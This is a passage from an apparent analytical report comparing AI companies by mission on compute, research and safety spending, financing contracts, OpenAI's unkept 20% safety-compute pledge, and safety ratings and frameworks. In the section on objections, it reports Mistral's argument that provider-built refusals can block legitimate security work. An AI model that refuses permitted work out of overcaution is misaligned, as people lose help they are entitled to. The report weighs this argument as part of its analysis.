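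### Missions and conduct in other industries

Researchers have studied how missions relate to profit more than how they relate to conduct. In a meta-analysis of about 20 years of research on mission statements, Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011) found a small positive association with financial performance. This may be because successful companies have more time to write mission statements, and profit does not measure how careful a company is.

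Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2016), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, define purpose as a concrete goal beyond making profit, which would include building AGI. They measured it by what employees believed rather than by official statements, averaging the answers to four survey statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". Their data covered 456,666 employees at 429 US-listed companies that applied for a list of the best places to work between 2006 and 2011.

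The researchers found no positive association between purpose alone and either return on assets or the market value of the company relative to its assets. They then separated companies that combined a sense of purpose with camaraderie from those that combined it with clear direction from management. Only the companies with clear direction did better. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on purpose with clarity was associated with an increase of 3.89% in return on assets, compared with a sample average of about 10%. That association disappeared once the researchers controlled for the previous year's return, so good results may have come before the sense of purpose. The association with market value shrank under the same test but did not disappear.

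The effect came from middle managers and professional staff. Senior executives reported the strongest sense of purpose, but their answers did not predict performance. For AI companies, this is a reason not to rely on interviews with founders, which supply many of the missions in the table of 17 companies. A survey of the engineers who decide when a model is ready might be a better guide. Gartenberg and colleagues also cite Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, who found that the values companies advertise on their websites do not predict their results.

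These companies volunteered for the survey, and they were larger and more profitable than most. The study also measured financial success, so it can show that a shared purpose may help a company achieve its goals, but not whether those goals include being careful. An AGI company with clear direction and committed staff might simply reach AGI sooner.

A closer parallel for conduct is the statement that 181 American chief executives signed in August 2019 through the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group for large companies. They promised to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the companies that signed had broken environmental and labour rules more often than others in the same industries. This may not indicate worse intentions, because the signatories were very large companies with more workplaces to inspect. Still, the study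 found no sign that the public promise identified the better-behaved companies, as one would expect of a statement that did not require signatories to change their conduct.

Hospitals may offer the best comparison with AI, because organisations with different legal purposes do similar work in the same market. Besley and Ghatak cite studies showing that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit ones do. So a mission that is part of an organisation's legal form can accompany a lasting difference in how it pays managers. But as managed care spread in the United States and competition increased, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Competition appears to have narrowed the difference, as the theory predicts when profit-seeking employers can offer more.

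Managers' pay is only one kind of conduct, and hospitals do not race to be first to a single invention that could harm everyone. The AI industry is also very small for this kind of comparison. With eight AGI-mission companies and four product-first ones, only a very large difference in conduct would stand out from the effects of country and budget. Gartenberg and colleagues could not establish that purpose caused better performance even with 917 yearly observations.

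## What company accounts show about compute and safety spending

Compute is the easiest of the three kinds of conduct to compare. Chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so evidence of them appears in companies' accounts and announcements. The fullest figures are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

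| Developer | Class | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI-mission | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed (Google) | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | AGI-mission | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mixed (Meta) | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | AGI-mission | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The AGI-mission companies rank first, third and fifth, the mixed companies' laboratories rank second and fourth, and most of the intervals overlap. xAI, in the last row, is also hard to classify because it is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, so the sorting rule would make it mixed.

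No product-first company appears in the table. Epoch AI (2026) started with the five largest American developers, which it believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. If so, Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek and Alibaba each had less than SpaceXAI, but Epoch's explorer doesn't yet include estimates for any of them. Epoch also knows little about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models.

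### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI explains its calculations in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its figure for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch adjusted this for rounding and for uncertainty about what the company had measured, then converted it into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and got 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

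The Anthropic figure has a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch multiplied about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt to get 1.19 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power in the memo is about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper. It may also have had less compute than the memo's figure implies.

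For Google and Meta, the main problem is working out how much of the parent company's compute goes to the laboratory. Epoch estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million H100s and had 69% of them, or 3.42 million, running. It assigns 46% of those to DeepMind, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta had about 1.72 million running, and Epoch assigns 52% of them to Meta's laboratory, plus a small amount of rented capacity. The laboratories' places in the ranking therefore depend on informed guesses about how the two companies divide their chips.

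The ranking may also have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI still planned to spend more in 2026, about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Anthropic had earlier presented its lower spending as a sign of responsibility. In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) argues instead that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought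 $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. This fits taekim's explanation, because a company that had held back out of caution would have had little reason to pay extra to catch up.

### Research compute compared with revenue

Research compute, which covers experiments and training, is a better guide than total compute to how much capability a company is trying to add, because total compute also includes what the company uses to serve customers. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies whose figures are detailed enough. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

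| Company | Period | Revenue | Total expenses | Research compute | Share of expenses | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,500 | 9,700 | 4,100 | 42% | $0.91 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 53 | 314 | 142 | 45% | $2.68 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 27 | 312 | 183 | 59% | $6.78 |

The Chinese figures come from the two companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. The revenue projection was close to the $4.6 billion Anthropic later reported for 2025.

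Per month, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai, even though all three companies have AGI missions. Because the table includes no product-first companies, it can't show whether they spend less.

These multiples are approximate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts MiniMax's research compute spending at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, almost the same as the other Epoch figure, which covers only nine months. If the longer period is right, Anthropic spent 29 times as much. The paper puts Z.ai's spending at $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025.

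Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one of these chips costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, $141 million would rent about 5,000 to 11,000 chips around the clock for a year, and $216 million would rent about 8,000 to 16,000. OpenAI was using roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research by the end of 2025. Even allowing for the different dates, that is more than 50 times the highest of these estimates. A company's wish to build AGI is therefore a very poor guide to how much compute it can buy. Money and access to chips probably explain most of the gap.

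Any young company with patient investors can spend heavily on research compute relative to its revenue, so even a ratio of $6.78 per dollar of revenue is not clear evidence that a company is committed to more than its current products. The ratio can also change quickly while the mission stays the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Anthropic's filing that its total compute and infrastructure costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, its quarterly compute bill rose from about $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

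OpenAI's accounts support the same conclusion. Research fell from about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, as ChatGPT and its other products grew, but spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion. Research spending grew despite its smaller share because successful products helped to pay for a much larger compute budget. A regulator who looked only at the shares might miss this growth and conclude that OpenAI was turning into an ordinary product company.

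This weakens the case that a product focus limits capability. A product-first company that sells little may have to keep its research small, but one that sells a lot can afford more research than an AGI company without customers, and competition for customers may give it a reason to do more.

A small research budget doesn't necessarily leave a company far behind. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A follower can skip some of this work by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' answers. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

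If followers save a lot this way, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide ranges. If followers do save a lot, a company like Mistral could stay close to the frontier on a budget that seems too small to be dangerous compared with OpenAI's.

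### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly from companies that made their money selling other things. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

The leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working supply at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that supply. The rest runs advertising systems, image generators, scientific models and smaller companies' language models, among other uses.

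This other use can be large. If DeepMind had 1.58 million of Google's 3.42 million running H100-equivalents, the other 1.84 million went to cloud customers, search, advertising and other services. That is slightly more than OpenAI used for everything. Meta used about 0.8 million outside its superintelligence laboratory, mainly for systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

These chips add little to frontier risk while they run video recommendations. But their owner can move some of them to frontier research faster than a rival can build a data centre. Meta already had large numbers of chips when it made frontier AI a higher priority in 2025, and Epoch thinks the share used by Meta's AI laboratory has probably grown since. A company with a product business can therefore have more compute available for frontier research than its current research spending suggests.

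The companies that own the chips are also buying many more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. By October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put the year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four plans total up to $740 billion.

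Not all of this planned capital spending is for AI, and Amazon's total, the highest of the four, includes warehouses. The spending also isn't comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion, because a company that builds a data centre pays for years of use in advance, while one that rents pays as it goes. But it shows that companies with customer-focused missions can have enormous amounts of compute.

Google's research spending is similar to OpenAI's. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research and development but include some legal and charitable costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development. Google probably gets more compute for its money, because it designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

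### Who finances whom

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows in the most detail how product businesses support an AGI company. The table uses contract details from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Rijo's updated figure for Google, Parekh's figure for the leases, and the Broadcom loan reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

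| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier provides in financing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | Bought $10.0 billion of shares in 2026; up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | Bought $5.0 billion of shares in 2026; up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | Owns shares |
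| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in five-year leases of Google-designed chips | Up to $42 billion in loans towards the rent |

Google uses some of the money it earns from advertising and cloud computing to buy Anthropic shares, and some of that money can return to Google when Anthropic pays it for computing power. Anthropic can also use Google's investment to train models that compete with Google's. Google gains as an investor and a supplier if Anthropic succeeds, even if DeepMind loses customers.

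Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, has no AGI laboratory but has a direct stake in Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's loans to Anthropic carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. SpaceX also supplies Anthropic, even though its own laboratory competes with it. SpaceX rents Anthropic data centres that xAI built for itself, and expects about $3.1 billion a month from the deal once all the capacity is ready.

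Google can defer part of its further investment in Anthropic if the company misses revenue targets, and Amazon's further investment becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. These conditions reward Anthropic for selling more and using more compute, but they don't require it to change its mission, whereas a donor's conditions can in Besley and Ghatak's model.

In November, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but it may not have to pay the full amount. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

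These contracts could make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. If it delayed a model for safety reasons, it would lose sales and still owe the minimum payments, though it could use the spare compute for safety research or for serving older models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It therefore seems able to afford a short pause, but a pause of several years would be much harder to sustain while meeting these obligations.

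Anthropic also wants to depend less on its rivals for compute. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, and could learn about its plans from its orders. Its answer is to lease dedicated data centres from other partners, through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. If this works, Anthropic will be more like Google, with a large long-term supply of compute under its own control.

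The claim that a product focus means low compute use is therefore false for the biggest product businesses. It may be true for Mistral, Cohere and Naver, but their budgets alone could explain their low use. IBM is harder to classify because it has a large business but no published estimate of its frontier compute.

Counting only a company's own models also misses the risk it could add by renting chips to a company that trains frontier models. Amazon, whose mission is about customers, built a group of data centres for Anthropic called Project Rainier. Its Indiana site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, around three-quarters of SpaceXAI's total at the time.

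### How much goes to safety

None of the 17 companies appears to publish its total safety spending, so their accounts can't be used to determine whether companies with AGI missions invest more in safety, which is the main claim in favour of those companies.

Epoch's expense breakdown has categories for compute, staff and other costs, which include any spending on safety work. Anthropic has told investors that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. It does not list safety research separately.

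Anthropic's legal form doesn't set an amount for safety spending either. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Directors could meet that duty with a large or modest safety budget.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. A company selling shares has good reason to sound normal, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of what the company spends on safety. The filing reports a $2.0 billion non-cash charge in the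 third quarter for matching employees' donations to charity, but investors have no similar figure for safety spending.

The nearest available number is Gan's calculation that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Other figures from the filing allow a rough check:

1. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in that half-year, and compute and infrastructure cost 55% of it, or about $9.0 billion.
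2. By Gan's calculation, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute spending, or $2.4 billion.
3. That is about 15 cents of compute for every dollar of revenue. Gan's figure for 2025, at most 38%, works out at about 56 cents.

The drop from 56 cents to 15 is steep, but Anthropic's total compute cost per dollar of revenue also fell by more than half. The 2025 figure fits Epoch's estimates, in which research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. The 73% figure is therefore plausible, but this check relies partly on the same filing, so it can't confirm the figure independently.

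The 73% figure includes use by free users, who are part of the product business, and Anthropic's own use of Claude. It also includes some safety work, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 73% goes to building more capable models, or that a large part of it goes to making them safe.

Gan's model helps show why the missing number matters. It starts with a laboratory assumed to put 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, raising the safety share to 14.8% with compute taken from serving customers lowers the chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, when the laboratory has less compute and its models are weaker, lowers it to 51%. Both results depend on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes.

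The best source of extra safety compute depends on how a laboratory already divides its chips. In Gan's main case, once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, cutting it harms customers less than taking compute from them directly. Anthropic's 73% is above that threshold, but its true research share may not be once compute for free users and internal use is excluded. A company that uses most of its compute to serve customers would more often have to give up sales to do more safety research. Product-first companies may therefore find it more expensive to add safety compute, even if their models are less dangerous.

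In 2024, Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research compute alone would be about $1.4 billion.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, led the team that was to use the compute.

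Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never provided anything close to 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A fifth of those would be about 21,000, or 1.2% of what OpenAI was using two years later. The pledge may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so the promised amount could have been somewhat larger, but it would still have soon become a small share of OpenAI's compute, which was growing fourfold every year.

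OpenAI had an AGI mission both when it made the pledge and when it dropped the team. The mission may explain why OpenAI made the pledge, but it did not prevent the compute from being used for other purposes. Such a pledge would be more informative if it were a percentage of current compute that an outside auditor could check.

### Staff, publications and outside research

The number of safety staff could substitute for a budget figure, but the available counts are rough. In August 2024, Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate left out people working on everyday safety, such as those who stop ChatGPT from giving harmful advice, and OpenAI may have moved some researchers to other teams.

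Support for outside researchers is easier to see because companies announce it. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched a $10 million grant programme for research on controlling superhuman AI. That sum could make a real difference to a university group, but it was about 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute the following year.

Counting publications would favour companies that publish a lot, and would miss safety work that companies keep private for commercial or security reasons. The count would also depend on what is classed as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its developer didn't intend, but also easier to sell. Gan finds that this overlap is a bigger problem for a regulator setting compute shares than uncertainty about how well safety research works. The overlap also means that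 a company required to report its safety spending could raise the figure by relabelling work it already does.

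## What safety ratings and published commitments show

Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so outside groups compare them by grading their policies, test reports and public statements. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. Its summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

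- Risk assessment: how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the record of incidents.
- Safety frameworks: the quality of a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people.
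- Governance: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

Seven outside experts graded the companies. Among them were Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, with an A+ worth 4.3 and an F worth 0, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

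| Company | Class | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI-mission | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | AGI-mission | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed (Google) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Mixed | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
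| Z.ai | AGI-mission | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Mixed (Alibaba) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | AGI-mission | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | AGI-mission | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Product-first | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The only product-first company came last, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that AGI companies are more careful.

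### One product-first company

The eight scores above Mistral's total 11.14, an average of 1.39. If the laboratories at Google, Meta and Alibaba count as AGI-mission, the AGI-mission average is 1.39, against 0.33 for Mistral. Classifying those laboratories by their parent companies' missions changes the result.

| Grouping | AGI-mission | Mixed | Product-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By laboratory | 1.39 (8 companies) | | 0.33 (1) |
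| By parent, with mixed companies as product businesses | 1.39 (5) | | 1.13 (4) |
| Three classes | 1.39 (5) | 1.40 (3) | 0.33 (1) |
| Three classes, with xAI as mixed | 1.57 (4) | 1.21 (4) | 0.33 (1) |

Reclassifying three companies cuts the gap from 1.06 points to 0.26. With three classes, the AGI-mission and mixed companies score almost the same, unless xAI counts as mixed because SpaceX now owns it. The only large difference that remains under every grouping is between Mistral and all the other companies.

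Mistral alone can't support a general finding about product-first companies. Even if mission had no effect on the scores, Mistral would have a one in nine chance of coming last. Scores also vary widely among the AGI-mission companies, with Anthropic scoring more than five times as high as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek is probably the fairest comparison for Mistral, because both have far less compute than the American leaders and both publish their models' weights. Their letter grades differ only in one of the six domains, current harms, where DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral got an F.

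Among the other eight companies, the five American ones average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. That gap of 1.04 points is about as large as the gap between the eight companies and Mistral, which has a different mission. Mission can't explain the gap between the American and Chinese companies, because all eight have an AGI goal somewhere in the company.

The index's selection criteria also limit the comparison. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly from the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on which model gives better answers, and from evidence of continued investment in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A company that sells modest models and stays away from the frontier would not qualify, however safe it was. If a product focus reduces risk mainly by keeping companies away from the frontier, the index leaves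 out the companies that show this effect.

### What the grades reward

The institute relies on public documents and a voluntary survey, and says it can't easily tell a company that hides its safety work from one that does none. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) average 1.83, while the four that did not answer average 0.58.

Answering helps a company because taking part is itself one of the indicators and the answers give the reviewers more to grade. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer. The 1.25-point gap therefore reflects differences in both openness and conduct, in unknown proportions.

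Most of the difference between the American and Chinese companies' ratings seems to be in what they write down and whom they let check it. When the letter grades are converted back into numbers, the American companies average about 1.9 for safety frameworks and the Chinese companies 0.5. For current harms, where benchmark results and incidents count for more than documents, the American companies average about 1.5 and the Chinese companies 1.4.

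This doesn't excuse Mistral, which also got an F for current harms. The institute reports that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the others on the safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help. But the current harms grade is an imperfect guide to frontier risk, because it also covers privacy, watermarks and military contracts. Poor records on child safety and sexualised images lowered Meta's and xAI's grades.

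Some indicators also measure belief in AGI. One is whether companies developing AGI have published a credible strategy for existential risk. On another, leaders get credit for publicly acknowledging catastrophic risks. On a third, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

A company that thinks AGI is a fantasy will tend to do badly on the first two indicators however well it guards its models. To that extent, the index rates product-first companies as less safe because they are product-first. Mistral would still rank last without the existential safety domain, though, because it also has the lowest grades overall in the other five.

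### Objections from Mistral and others

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need for their work. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that power.

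Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that publishes its weights can do very little to stop them. Benchmarks that give models higher scores for refusing dangerous requests also penalize a design choice that Mistral defends. When it launched Large 4 in October 2026, Mistral argued that refusals built in by the provider can block legitimate security work, including during an attack.

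But most of the index doesn't depend on how a company releases its models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, adopt a whistleblowing policy and answer a survey without changing its release policy. Z.ai and Alibaba have also published the weights of many models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

The argument about customers' controls also works better for ordinary business risks than for frontier risk. A bank can add filters that stop its chatbot from giving illegal financial advice, but someone who downloads the same model to plan a cyberattack won't add any. Mistral describes leaving such filters to customers as giving them control, but it also means the model lacks a safeguard against that attacker.

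Another objection is to the institute itself. Axios points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute also wants the index to put pressure on companies through their reputations.

That background could easily make the grades harsher, but harsher grades for everyone would not change the ranking. The reviewers were also hard on companies that share their worries, and several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. A bias against companies that dismiss the danger is more plausible, and the Future of Life Institute calls Mistral the most dismissive of the nine.

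Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, hasn't tried to change that impression. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He also said in the interview that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies business customers with software to monitor their agents. He therefore takes at least one kind of loss of control seriously, and treats it as a problem a supplier can help customers manage.

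For Chinese companies, the objection is that state rules bind them more than voluntary commitments do. Chinese rules require developers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments before offering a service to the public, and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and the loss of a licence. A Chinese company could therefore do a lot of testing that it doesn't report in a published framework.

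The institute gave reviewers a summary of these rules to consider. It also noted that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". State regulation may explain why Chinese companies publish so little, but it isn't evidence that the companies have equivalent safeguards against the most severe harms.

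The index also does not measure how much new capability a company adds. It is mostly evidence about safeguards, so eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using it to judge how a supplier is run, not to rank products. Nobody knows how to convert a score of 2.66 or 0.33 into a share of dangerous uses stopped, so the index can't show whether Anthropic or Mistral contributes more to frontier risk.

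### Safety frameworks at twelve companies

Two studies of safety frameworks include more product-first companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which of nine elements each safety framework contains. These elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting deployment or development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023.

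Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a more demanding test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, grading the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. These four parts count equally. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

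Three of the twelve companies are new to the comparison. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, calls its framework an "AGI Readiness Policy", so Magic counts here as AGI-mission. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and the chip designer Nvidia provisionally count as product-first. The table totals METR's elements for each company.

| Company | Class | SaferAI score | METR elements (of 9) |
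|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI-mission | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | AGI-mission | 33% | 9 |
| xAI | AGI-mission | 16% | 6 |
| Magic | AGI-mission | 11% | 7 |
| Meta | Mixed | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed (Google) | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | Mixed | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | Mixed | 18% | 8 |
| G42 | Product-first | 24% | 9 |
| Nvidia | Product-first | 16% | 5 |
| Naver | Product-first | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | Product-first | 8% | 4 |

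On SaferAI's scores, the AGI-mission companies average 23.5%, the mixed companies 19.3% and the product-first companies 14.5%. This is the best evidence so far that an AGI mission goes with more careful policies, since it compares four companies with four others. On METR's count, the mixed companies average 8.8 elements, the AGI-mission companies 7.8 and the product-first companies 5.8.

The 9-point gap in SaferAI's scores could still be luck. There are 70 ways to divide these eight companies into two groups of four, and in 8 of them the first group leads by at least as much. The gap also disappears without Anthropic and OpenAI, because the AGI-mission average falls to 13.5%, slightly below the product-first average. G42 similarly raises the product-first average, and the other three companies in that group average only 11.3%. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework before grading it.

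Cohere's framework shows more clearly how a product focus might affect safety policy. It concentrates on malware, child sexual abuse material, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which could harm a business that uses Cohere's models. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that copies itself or acts on its own, saying that research into these dangers is immature. Nvidia's framework also covers discrimination, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both companies seem to have started from what could go wrong for a customer.

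Other product-first companies don't fit that pattern. Naver's framework covers loss of control, which Meta's did not when METR compared them. G42's framework focuses on biological weapons and cyberattacks, much like Meta's, and contains all nine of METR's elements. So a product-first company can write a policy about catastrophic risk, and Cohere's omissions may reflect the limited abilities of its models as much as its mission.

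### Companies without a framework

SaferAI graded only companies that had published a framework, so companies without one don't lower the averages, though they arguably should. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework in Seoul and had not published one: Mistral, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

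Checking all 17 companies in the opening table against METR's December 2025 list gives a different picture from the scores.

| Class | Published a framework | Published, excluding Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-mission | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Mixed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Product-first | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Product-first companies were a little more likely than AGI-mission ones to have published a framework. This is because none of the five Chinese companies had published one, and four of those five have an AGI mission. Outside China, the only company with an AGI goal and no framework was SSI, which had not released a model. Among product-first companies, Cohere and Naver had published frameworks, Mistral had not, and IBM was not on METR's list.

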